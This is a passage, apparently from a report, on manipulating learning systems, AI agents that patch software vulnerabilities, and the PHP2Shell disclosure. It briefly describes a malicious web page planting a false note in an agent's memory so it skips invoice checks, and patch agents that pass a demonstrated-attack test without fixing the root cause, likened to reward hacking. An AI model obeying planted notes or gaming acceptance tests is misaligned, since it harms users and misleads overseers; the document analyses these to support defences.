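The learner has no regret at the end, because it earned a total of 0 and no single action played throughout would have earned more. The failure appears in its swap regret, which measures how much more the learner would have earned by replacing one of its actions with another every time it played it. In the 450 rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned 1 each time, so its swap regret is 450.

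A no-swap-regret algorithm also keeps this quantity small. Such a learner would switch from Right to Middle, because Middle did better in the rounds when it was playing Right. Deng and colleagues proved that against these algorithms the exploiter can't earn more than the leader-follower value plus an amount that becomes negligible per round. The same cap applies to any no-regret learner that has only two actions or plays a game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

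The vulnerable algorithms are what Deng and colleagues call mean-based, which means they rarely play an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. Several standard methods belong to this class. A model that its owner refits on all past data resembles them, since the owner picks whichever version has the best overall record. The two-action result doesn't apply to a spam filter, even though the filter only accepts or rejects, because the owner's actions are the enormous number of possible filters to choose from.

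A kicker and a goalkeeper have exactly opposed interests, so a no-regret goalkeeper limits how much the kicker can gain. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that, under certain conditions, the kicker's extra gain still grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of kicks. At that rate, four times as many kicks bring twice the total gain but half the gain per kick. They also find that when the goalkeeper has inaccurate information, such as unreliable scouting reports, a kicker who keeps to one fixed mix of left and right can gain only a limited total. But a kicker who adjusts to the goalkeeper's typical response can still achieve the square-root rate if that response leaves a profitable reply.

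An exploiter may struggle to find the *best* plan. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that when interests aren't exactly opposed, no efficient method can always get close to the best plan against a mean-based learner, unless P = NP. This is weak protection because it concerns the hardest games, and an exploiter needs only a profitable plan, such as the single switch halfway through in the example.

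### Patient opponents and slow updates

An owner can also remove the reason to mislead the system. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $10 for a weekly delivery and the seller asks $8. Buying this week gains the buyer $2. But if the seller's pricing software treats a refusal as a sign that the price is too high and permanently cuts it to $5, refusing once saves the buyer $3 in every later week.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, propose making the software wait before it acts on what it has seen. People usually value money later less than money now. If the buyer values each week's savings at 90% of the previous week's, and the price cut comes D weeks after the refusal, the savings are worth

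3 × 0.9ᴰ / (1 − 0.9) dollars

With a delay of one week, that is $27, far more than the $2 the buyer gives up. With a delay of 26 weeks, it is $1.94, so the buyer is better off buying. For an impatient buyer who values each week at half the previous one, a delay of two weeks is enough to make buying the better choice.

Haghtalab and colleagues generalise this calculation. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is the weight people give to the next round, a delay of D rounds means nobody will give up more than δᴰ/(1 − δ) of payoff in any round to mislead the learner. The learner then has to tolerate only small distortions in its observations. It can also save up observations and update in batches. In several settings, including pricing, the delay then adds to the learner's losses once instead of multiplying them.

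The drawback is that the owner has to wait longest for the most patient opponents, who are likely to be the most dangerous. A state-backed intruder, for example, may plan years ahead. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry) considers the extreme case of people who care only about where the system ends up, so delay makes no difference to them.

Cen and colleagues study ordinary users rather than attackers. TikTok users have changed how they scroll after learning that scrolling shapes their feed, and a Facebook user may skip an interesting post for fear of getting dozens like it. The researchers show that this behaviour can even help a platform while its algorithm stays the same. But the platform can no longer tell whether a user found a skipped post boring. If it uses such data to predict how a different algorithm would perform, the prediction can be arbitrarily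 wrong. The researchers suggest giving users less reason to plan their behaviour around the algorithm, for instance by offering a choice of algorithms or a direct way to say what they want. That should work for people who roughly share the platform's aims, but is unlikely to work for spammers.

Language models give outsiders more ways to influence what a system learns. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and dishonest users can submit misleading ones. Some AI agents also save notes from one task and consult them in later ones, so a false note can change an agent's behavior without any retraining. If a malicious web page gets an agent to record that a certain supplier's invoices need no checking, the agent may skip the check on every later invoice from that supplier, even after the page is gone. Recording where each note came from lets the owner give less weight to notes from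 untrusted sources and delete every note from a source that turns out to be malicious.

### Fast learning and safe learning

The running average shows the conflict between stopping gaming and resisting manipulation. The weight on the newest reading was 0.1, but the owner could choose a different weight. The table compares how long the intruder needs to raise the average by 80 with how long the average takes to move halfway to its new level after an honest, lasting change in traffic.

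| Weight on newest reading | Intruder needs | Half of an honest change takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 days | 1 day |
| 0.1 | 40 days | 7 days |
| 0.01 | 400 days | 69 days |

Slowing the detector's learning tenfold slows manipulation and the patching of ordinary tricks about equally. The pricing software has the same tradeoff, since its 26-week delay would also leave any ordinary trick working for half a year. Owners who refit often on fresh outcomes close gaps quickly, but they also give each recent case more influence over the next model.

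The owner can help catch the intruder by keeping a frozen copy of the detector's original average, 100, and investigating whenever the current average differs from it by more than 30. The intruder would trip this check on day 16. Legitimate growth would eventually trip it too, so a person has to find the cause before replacing the frozen copy. If the owner replaces the copy automatically every week, the check will miss the intruder, who moves the average by only 14 in that time.

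Learning quickly what to block and slowly what to allow makes blind spots harder to create, but it makes attacks like the dictionary emails easier. A filter that retrains on a single reported jailbreak, as in the rapid response experiments, could learn to refuse harmless requests if someone falsely reported one as an attack. Also training it on ordinary prompts, as in those experiments, limits the damage. The owner could also let quick blocks expire unless a slower check against trusted data confirms them, so that a false report does harm for days rather than indefinitely.

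## How software patches are generated and tested automatically

An ordinary program doesn't learn from the data it receives, so exploiters can't weaken a root-cause fix by feeding the program misleading inputs. Writing a fix used to take a programmer days or weeks. AI agents can now propose and test one in under an hour, but determining whether the patch removes the fault is harder.

### From a crash to a submitted patch

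Automated repair usually starts with an input that makes the program fail. A fuzzer finds one by running the program on huge numbers of randomly varied inputs. Extra checks in the test version, called sanitizers, stop the program as soon as it does something forbidden, such as reading outside its allocated memory. Security researchers call an input that triggers such a failure a proof of vulnerability, because anyone can run it and see the failure. Language models can also write these inputs after reading the code, which helps when the program accepts only a complicated format, such as a valid PDF, that random variation would rarely produce.

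Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the seven systems that reached the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest in automated repair. All seven followed roughly the same steps after finding a flaw:

1. Work out the cause from the sanitizer's report and the source code. The report includes the crash stack, a list of the functions that were running when the program failed.
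2. Edit the source code.
3. Rebuild the program, rerun the proof of vulnerability, and run the project's ordinary tests (one team skipped these). If anything fails, return the error to the agent and try again.
4. Remove duplicates, since one patch often fixes several crashes, and submit the rest.

According to *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), the patching agents in the contest had the full source code, a working proof of vulnerability, the code that feeds inputs to the program, and scripts that test its normal functions. A bug report from a stranger may include none of these.

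Automated patching had a low success rate at first. Meta (2025) cites an early Google system whose language models fixed 15% of the crashes found by fuzzing.

### Results of the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In the final, the teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on projects built from real open-source software, such as the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), compared with 37% and 25% in the previous year's semifinal. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Zhang and colleagues report that the systems also found 25 flaws in the real software that the organisers hadn't planted, and patched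 12.

DARPA also reports an average cost of about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this average covers any successful submission, including a proof of a flaw without a patch or a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report, so it is not the average cost of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 flaws they patched, though much of that paid for several teams to do the same work. The winner, Team Atlanta, spent about $103,000 and submitted 31 correct patches, or roughly $3,300 per patch, including the cost of finding the flaws.

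Much of the difference in scores came from ordinary engineering. Two leading systems stopped scoring around the time they had to handle Wireshark, whose compiled test programs took up about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

*PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organisers checked the submitted patches by hand after the contest. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches were wrong, as were 21% of those from the runner-up, Trail of Bits. Two other teams got more than two-thirds wrong, mostly through bursts of bad submissions on a few projects. Under the contest's scoring, a team that got half its submissions on a project wrong lost only 6% of its points there. Maintainers of a real project would probably stop reading the patches if half of them were wrong.

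Simpler agents made more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues gave the same 63 flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running a model from early 2025. It produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but experts judged 20 of them (38%) to be wrong. They judged 26 of 57 (46%) to be wrong for a second simple agent. Some of the wrong patches cut off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. One stopped an image library from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours, and another removed a line that released memory, which caused a memory leak.

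In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, the best agents correctly patched about 45 of the 63 flaws, up from 33 for Claude Code a year earlier. The share of their patches that were correct rose from about 62% to about 80%.

### Patch the Planet

In June 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits launched an effort with OpenAI to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. The firm's *Introducing Patch the Planet* describes the first week. OpenAI's models searched for flaws by fuzzing the software, looking for variants of old flaws, and comparing libraries that are supposed to behave identically. The firm's engineers then confirmed which findings were real, corrected their severity, and worked on fixes with the maintainers, the people who run each project. The engineers were needed partly because models rate almost everything as critical unless someone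 specifies what matters to the project.

In that week they filed 51 issues and 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) across 19 projects, and maintainers had already merged 37 of the pull requests. Engineers had chosen what to submit, other changes were still under review, and many of the merged ones added tests, scanning tools or features, so the 58% merge rate doesn't measure how often machine-written security patches succeed. The maintainers of one project, aiohttp, wrote all eight fixes themselves within hours of receiving the reports.

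The engineers still saved a lot of time finding flaws. In under a day, one model built a set of fuzzing tools that Trail of Bits estimates would have taken an expert two to three weeks. The firm concludes that finding flaws is now much easier than confirming them and writing patches that maintainers will accept.

### Blocking an attack without fixing the fault

A patch can pass every step of the pipeline and leave the program open to attack. Take the earlier example of a program with room for only 256 characters, and suppose that two parts of it save users' names:

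```c
void save_name(char *slot, const char *text, size_t length) {
    memcpy(slot, text, length);        // slot holds 256 characters
}

void log_in(struct request *r) {
    if (r->length > 256) return;       // the patch
    save_name(r->slot, r->text, r->length);
}

void rename_user(struct request *r) {
    save_name(r->slot, r->text, r->length);    // still open
}
```

Suppose a proof of vulnerability crashes a program by logging in with a 300-character name. An agent reads the crash report, sees `log_in` in the list of running functions, and adds a length check there. The program rebuilds, the attack fails, and the ordinary tests pass because none of them uses a long name. But an attacker can still send the same 300 characters through `rename_user`. Both functions call `save_name`, so putting the check there fixes the root cause and also protects any calls to it that programmers add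 later.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in the compiler, it sometimes didn't. The part of mruby that runs the compiled program then looked for a list that wasn't there and read memory it shouldn't have. The developers corrected the compiler, while an AI agent added a check at the point of the crash that the value received was a list. Other routines with the same problem could still crash. Worse, if the first argument happened to be a list, the program passed the check and silently continued with the wrong arguments.

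The pipeline's acceptance test is itself a decision rule that uses the demonstrated attack as a proxy for security. An agent that keeps editing until the test passes may satisfy the proxy without making the program secure, much as a model in training exploits a mistake in its grader. The crash report makes this more likely because it shows where the program failed, which may be far from the mistake that caused the failure.

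### Benchmarks with stricter checks

Many benchmarks for repair agents share the weakness of counting a patch as correct once the original attack fails. Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to measure how much this matters. Its 213 flaws in C and C++ programs were all chosen because the official fix changed code outside the crash stack, so an agent that looks only where the program crashed will usually patch the wrong place.

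They also used fuzzers to find other inputs that triggered the same flaw, typically a few dozen, and checked that each patch stopped all of them. They then ran the patched program on harmless inputs, compared its output with that of a correctly repaired version, and ran the project's own tests.

The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97% of tasks. It stopped all related crashes in 82% and preserved normal behaviour in 71%, but did both in only 59%. Across 11 agents, checking only the original crash inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks, and raising the spending limit fivefold made little difference.

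These tasks are harder than average. In an older benchmark that Shen and colleagues also examined, only 92 of 300 official fixes lay outside the crash stack, so agents probably do better than 59% on a typical flaw. However, about a quarter of the agents' patches on the older benchmark closely resembled the developers' published fixes, which suggests that the models had memorized them in training. PatchBench makes memorized fixes harder to reuse by moving old flaws into newer versions of each program and rewriting the surrounding code.

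Checking only whether a patch stops the original crash can hide differences between models. In the same agent framework, GPT-5 stopped 96% of the original crashes and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 98%. On the full set of checks, however, GPT-5 solved 42% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58%.

Researchers at Northwestern University found a similar gap when they ran AI patches for 112 flaws in 84 open-source projects against the tests that maintainers had written for the official fixes. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that the newest Claude model they tried stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61%. For one flaw in PHP, a patch could stop the crash by returning an error for any unusual input, which also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle.

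Some of the measured successes and failures came from the test setup. One agent with web access fetched the official fix within its first four actions. Another wrote a correct fix, but its own test clashed with the maintainers' test file, so the benchmark marked the fix wrong. Telling agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on C and C++ flaws by 20 percentage points, an improvement a company could get without waiting for a better model.

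### Repair guided by root causes or by new attacks

Giving the agent more evidence about the cause of a flaw can improve its patches. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) built Kumushi, which fuzzes the program for up to 12 hours to find different inputs that trigger the same flaw. It records which functions run before each crash and combines this with an analysis of how data moves through the code. Functions that appear in many crashes are more likely to be near the cause, so Kumushi ranks them and gives the agent the top 20 to start from.

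In the automatic checks on 178 flaws, Kumushi did no better than Codex. But when experts compared the patches without knowing which system had written them, they preferred Kumushi's for 68 flaws and Codex's for 39, and saw no difference for 37. They also found that more of Kumushi's patches fixed the root cause. Twelve hours of fuzzing is reasonable for a flaw nobody else knows about, but it is a long wait if attackers are already using the flaw.

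Another method applies adversarial training to code by attacking each patch before accepting it. In *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes an exploit and a second patches the program. The first agent then looks for a different way to exploit the same flaw in the patched version. The final patch has to block every attack that worked.

They tried it on 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a new way in after the patch had blocked the original attack. To measure the benefit, the researchers kept a separate set of attacks that neither agent saw:

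| Hidden attacks | Blocked by Claude Code in a single pass | Blocked after repeated attack and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the official fix blocks | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Attacks that still work after the official fix | 42.1% | 62.5% |

Repeatedly attacking and repairing the code helps, but about 15% of the attacks that the official fix stops still get past the automated patches. As with the Go programs, failing to find another attack doesn't prove that none exists. Code is easier to repair than a Go program, though, because an attack that reveals a second route to the same fault may lead the agent to a place where one check blocks every route.

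### The 1Password study

The least favourable results for AI patches come from *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet that the password-manager company 1Password published in August 2026. The researchers chose six serious flaws in open-source software, including the Linux kernel, Chrome and the mail server Exim. All became public between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The researchers deliberately picked complex flaws, whose official fixes changed several files, functions or code paths.

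The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each model wrote 540 patches per flaw, 20 for each combination of nine prompts and three setups. One setup allowed a single attempt, another let the model revise its patch after a validator had checked it, and the third let it work freely. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause or the fix, to imitate developers who misunderstand a flaw. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model had looked for the official patch, leaving 6,080 patches.

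1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results:

- 26.0% fixed the flaw without changing anything else that mattered.
- 20.1% fixed it but altered the program's behaviour. In the invented example, a patch that rejected every name over 200 characters would belong here, because it would stop both attacks but lock out a user with a 230-character name.
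- 53.9% left the flaw open, introduced a new one, or both.

The share of clean fixes was 31% when the models had only correct information and 15% when they had wrong information about the cause or fix. This matters for security because someone could steer a project's repair agent towards a bad patch by sending a misleading bug report.

An attempt cost $2.11 with OpenAI's model and $2.81 with Anthropic's. At the average success rate, a clean fix takes about four attempts, or roughly $10, although the rate varied widely between flaws. 1Password's figures exclude the cost of identifying the clean patch among the four, which is far higher.

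### What the critics found

The two models graded the patches, which is a weakness in the study. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, points out that, according to the paper, the automated grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time. The answer key was also wrong for the Linux flaw. The maintainers' first fix contained an error that they corrected in their next change, but the graders treated that first fix as correct. As a result, the graders caught the same error in only 24 of the 248 AI patches that contained it.

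The post presents these mistakes as evidence that the study misled readers about AI patches, but they made the patches look better than they were by letting faulty ones count as clean. Correcting them would lower the 26% figure. The graders may also have made mistakes in the opposite direction, so the true figure is uncertain.

Trail of Bits published a more useful criticism in September 2026, which Wheeler summarises in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Some of the study's prompts told the agents to apply a wrong fix or prohibited them from testing their work, and the study used the models' default settings instead of the highest available effort. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit that came with the flaw, after excluding cases in which the model appeared to have used the official fix.

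The 86% and the 26% can both be right, because blocking one exploit is a much easier test than closing every known route without changing the program's behaviour. Trail of Bits itself calls 86% far too generous as a measure of repair, Wheeler notes. The same gap appears in the other studies:

| Patches | Stopped the demonstrated attack | Passed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| PatchBench, best agent | 97% | 59% |
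| Northwestern study, newest Claude model | about 90% | about 61% |
| 1Password study, both models | 86% | 26% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the flaws and the stricter checks differ, and the 86% in the last row is based on about half as many patches as the 26%. But the 1Password study has the lowest result under the stricter check, and its prompts are only part of the reason, since the models produced clean fixes just 31% of the time even with correct information. The complexity of the six flaws probably also contributed, and the limits on testing and effort may have too. PatchBench covers far more flaws and checks patches by running them, so it is a better guide to what a well-equipped agent can do, at least for C and C++.

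The main parties had interests in the outcome. 1Password used the paper to introduce a new research team. Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, and the paper uses two patches from that project to illustrate the limits of AI repair. Hussain (2026), who also used to work at Trail of Bits, adds in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that all three authors had come to 1Password from there, and criticises the paper for ignoring earlier research. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models. Anthropic replied to 1Password that checks should run the patched program instead of relying on a model to inspect the code, and that experts should still make the final decision.

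1Password updated the study in October and conceded that the study's constraints may have limited the agents' performance. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the study's percentages are for agents that a careful company would no longer choose. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on PatchBench suggests that newer models would do noticeably better.

### How often people get it right

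None of these studies tested human programmers on the same flaws under the same conditions, so nobody knows how a person would have scored. The stricter checks can't provide a human baseline either, because they use a human fix as the correct answer, so maintainers automatically score 100% on tests they wrote for their own patch.

The available evidence shows that human patches often fail in the same way. In 2016 the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library, fixed a flaw that let an archive write files outside its intended folder. Their patch checked whether each file's path began with the folder's path. A path beginning `/tmp/target_EVIL` also begins with `/tmp/target`, so an attacker could still write to a neighbouring folder whose name began the same way. The developers closed that gap more than nine years later. Iranmanesh and colleagues found 14 attacks that official fixes had missed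 and only later updates stopped.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even developers who knew a program well frequently fixed the symptom instead of the cause. Shen and colleagues had to drop some flaws from PatchBench because the official patch hadn't removed the cause. In the dispute over the 1Password study, flyingpenguin points out that the Linux maintainers' first fix was faulty, as was the fix that the maintainers of the web server freenginx used instead of a patch from Trail of Bits. These two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the other examples come from researchers who were looking for bad fixes.

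The speed comparison is also rough. Shen and colleagues compare 45 minutes per patch in DARPA's contest with the average of 52 days that software makers took to fix a reported flaw in 2021, according to Google's Project Zero. The 52 days include waiting for someone to read the report, review the patch and prepare a release, and automatic patch generation shortens only part of that time.

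## How a published patch helps attackers

Releasing a software patch protects the machines that install it, but also helps attackers find the fault in the machines that don't. Many owners take days or weeks to update, and their safety in the meantime depends heavily on how fast attackers can turn the patch into a working attack.

### Finding the fault by comparing versions

The earlier program had room for only 256 characters, and the repaired version has a new line that rejects longer names. Anyone who compares the two versions can infer from that line that long names used to cause trouble and that every unpatched copy still accepts them. Without the patch, an attacker would have to search the whole program. If the new check blocks only one of several ways to trigger the fault, the comparison also helps attackers find the others.

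Attackers can do this without the source code by comparing the compiled files that users install, though that is harder. With open-source software, they may not have to wait for the release, because developers often publish each change as they make it. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that funds work on the programming language used by roughly 70% of websites, warns in *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) that a public change titled "fix SQL injection in login handler" already discloses the flaw.

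An attacker who knows where a fault is must still find an input that reaches it, then turn the resulting failure into something useful, such as control of the machine. AI models now do part of this work. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, says that anyone can now turn a patch, or even a compiled program, into an exploit much faster than before. In November 2026 Google reported finding an AI tool built to turn patches into exploits.

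### How many machines are still open

Suppose that half of the machines still without a fix install it every 7 days. Then

share still open after t days = 0.5^(t/7)

An attacker who needs one day to build an exploit finds about 91% of machines still vulnerable, while one who needs 14 days finds 25%.

The last column of the table adds up the time that machines stay open once the exploit exists, averaged over all machines.

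| Exploit ready after | Half of the remaining machines update every | Still open at that point | Average exposure per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 days | 25% | 2.5 days |
| 1 day | 7 days | 91% | 9.1 days |
| 1 day | 6 days | 89% | 7.7 days |
| 1 day | 2 days | 71% | 2.0 days |

Cutting exploit development from two weeks to one day makes the exposure 3.6 times as large. If owners then updated half of the remaining machines every 6 days instead of every 7, the exposure would fall by only about 16%. They would have to update about three times as fast to cancel out the attackers' gain.

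Software makers can also give the patch to large hosting companies in advance, under a promise of secrecy known as an embargo. If those companies run half of the machines and install the patch as soon as it becomes public, only 45% of machines are still open to attack after one day. This works only if nobody leaks the flaw before the patch is public.

### The PHP2Shell flaws

On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. Both were in the parts of PHP that manage memory and handle errors, which nearly every request uses.

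The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer repairing another fault in 2024 noticed the first signs of one of the two flaws. Nobody had a working attack, and every proposed fix had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The security team decided by consensus and feared releasing the wrong fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this delay "a structural failure", and the team has begun to allow majority decisions.

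The flaw became urgent after PHP joined Patch the Planet, OpenAI's effort with Trail of Bits. The security firm Calif began an audit on July 30 and reported a working attack on August 11. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and OpenAI and another firm, Wiz, later reported more ways to exploit it. The PHP team had left the flaw alone partly because, until these reports, nobody knew how to exploit it.

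The repair then took ten weeks and was kept secret. The same mistake could occur in many places in PHP's code, and Dusch told Barnes that missing a single one would have meant another release. The developers prepared fixes for four supported versions and helped others adapt the fixes to older versions. PHP's developers publish only source code, so the makers of Linux systems such as Debian and Red Hat also had to build and package the repaired version. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepared rules to protect sites that didn't update right away.

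Ten weeks wasn't enough to find every flaw. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

### The leaks and the shutdowns

The flaws stayed secret until October 20, about two days before the planned release, when their catalogue numbers began to circulate online. Calif also mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies kept spreading after it deleted the original. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the PHP Foundation believes the video sped up other people's work on exploits.

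The developers moved the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on October 21. They could not release immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix. At 07:41 that morning Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-made software packages, published patched copies of PHP without waiting for the other distributors. Attackers could then study the fix while most PHP users had no way to install it.

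Some attackers had started before the patch was released. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17. Amazon also reported some exploitation before the release. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, takes this as a sign that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. The PHP Foundation, however, had not identified any working exploit by the release. Both accounts could be true if the early attempts failed, or if Amazon saw attacks that the PHP team didn't.

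On release day, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. A site can't be used while it is offline, but its owner gains time to install the patch before anyone can attack.

### Emergency or overreaction?

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the mass hacking many people expected had not happened by October 26. The security firm Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its statement linking an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, and Sophos, another security firm, also wrote that mass exploitation had not arrived. Dusch had checked several of the exploits shown off on social media and found that they worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP.

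GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports that the company's sensors, which include deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, had recorded 209,276 exploitation attempts from 414 addresses by October 28. Two attempts had succeeded, both from the same address, and the first came more than six days after the flaws became public. Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, had recorded 35 successful attacks by October 26, but on decoys set up to make the attack easy.

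These figures give only a rough measure of how long attackers needed. GreyNoise started counting on October 21, and some of its sensors may not have run a vulnerable version of PHP. A careful attacker with a valuable exploit also wouldn't use it on random addresses. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on October 28 that China-linked hackers had used PHP2Shell against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the US government. So there were a small number of serious attacks, but no mass exploitation.

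In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether this had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. The case for an emergency is that an attack could work on the default settings of software that most websites use, and that Trail of Bits had an unpublished exploit that its chief executive said worked on ordinary production servers. But the flaws proved hard to exploit reliably, so owners who spent the night updating, or took their sites down, may have had more time than they thought.

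The lack of mass attacks can't settle this, because the patching and shutdowns may have prevented them. The many servers that nobody patched are a better test. If attackers had had a reliable exploit in the first week, they could have broken into those servers in large numbers. Apparently they didn't, which suggests that much of the protection came from the difficulty of the attack. But on October 21 nobody could know how long that would last. An AI model or a skilled researcher might have produced a reliable exploit the next day, so updating immediately was sensible, even though predictions of imminent mass hacking were wrong, at least for October.

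Many servers will stay vulnerable for much longer. PHP's official patches cover only version 8.2 and later, and Greig cites an estimate by Cisco Talos, a security research group, that about half of the vulnerable systems may never be patched. If so, 95% of machines in the model above would be vulnerable after one day, and 63% after 14. An attacker who took 14 days would find two-thirds as many targets as one who took a day, and getting patches to abandoned servers would matter more than publishing them sooner.

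### The dispute over secrecy periods

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release by arguing that flaws have become easy to find. In the account that Barnes (2026) summarises in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, one of the original researchers told Chainguard on October 16 that something was coming in PHP. That night the company found the same flaw using its own tools and a basic prompt to an AI model. Lorenc concluded that attackers could do the same. He also cited how much had already leaked and other security companies' reports of exploits in use.

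Some people in security had argued in August and September that attackers can now find a flaw just from a rumour that it exists. Attackers used to need the patch to know where to look. If a model can search all of a program's code in a night, they may only need to know that PHP has a critical flaw. The PHP Foundation's August guide already told maintainers to avoid vague teasers, which "invite people to go looking".

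Chainguard's experience supports the argument, but it is a single case, and the person describing it has a decision to defend. Chainguard is also a security company with its own search tools, so an ordinary criminal might need longer. Still, Calif and OpenAI had reported the same root cause on the same day in August, so at least two groups had found it without a leak.

The rumour argument also creates a problem for official warnings. On October 20, PHP's security team announced that it would fix two critical flaws the next day, but did not describe them (Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*). Administrators need such a notice so that someone is at work when the patch arrives, but it can also give attackers a reason to start searching for the flaws.

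Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, disputes Lorenc's main justification, saying that nobody had confirmed any exploits and that the reports were only of people probing and trying. He also says that Chainguard acted without telling the PHP team, while Lorenc says he notified the group of companies immediately. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that somebody is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it.

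Barnes's point about probing is persuasive, though the harm from Chainguard's decision was probably small. The early release gave attackers about six more hours with the fix. GreyNoise recorded its first related scan 55 minutes after Chainguard published, but the catalogue numbers had been circulating since the day before, so the scan may have been unrelated to the release. Six hours is about 2% of the development time for an exploit that takes two weeks to build, and a quarter for one that takes a day. As exploit development gets faster, a broken embargo does more damage, but attackers are also more likely to find the flaw during a long embargo.

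### Faster responses leave less time for checks

One response is to shorten the secrecy period, which leaves less time for leaks and for attackers to find the flaw independently. Close to 100 vendors took part in the PHP embargo. If each had a 1-in-200 chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 39%. But the developers needed much of the ten weeks to search for every instance of the fault, and they still missed some. Even bringing the release forward by one day was hard on the developer Daniel Scherzer, who published the changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours of sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

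Simultaneous release would keep attackers from studying one vendor's patch while other vendors' customers wait for theirs. But a vendor whose tests fail the evening before release would have to delay everyone, leave its own customers exposed, or ship a patch that failed its tests. With a hundred vendors, at least one is likely to face that choice.

Automatic installation shortens exposure the most. A browser maker can send an update straight to its users, while a PHP fix has to pass through several organisations before it reaches a server. If each one installed and forwarded updates automatically, most machines could have the fix within hours. But administrators often test an update on a copy of their site first. Automatic installation removes that step, so a faulty patch would spread as fast as a good one.

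Companies can also have AI agents write fixes instead of waiting for the maintainers. This may be the only option for some old versions of PHP. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. But a company working alone lacks the maintainers' knowledge of where else the fault might occur, so its fix is more likely to be incomplete.

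Owners can reduce this pressure by blocking the attack while they test the real fix, as firewall rules did for some PHP sites. Two days after the main release, PHP's developers warned of a related but less serious flaw and advised administrators to switch off one upload setting until the next regular update. An administrator can reverse a settings change in seconds if it breaks something, so it needs less testing than a change to how PHP manages memory.

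## What happens when patches arrive faster than people can review them

PHP's developers spent ten weeks on two fixes and still left one incomplete. A project that receives dozens of machine-written patches a day can give each one only a few minutes. Its review capacity, the number of patches people can check properly in a given time, then limits how fast it can safely repair its software.

### The review queue

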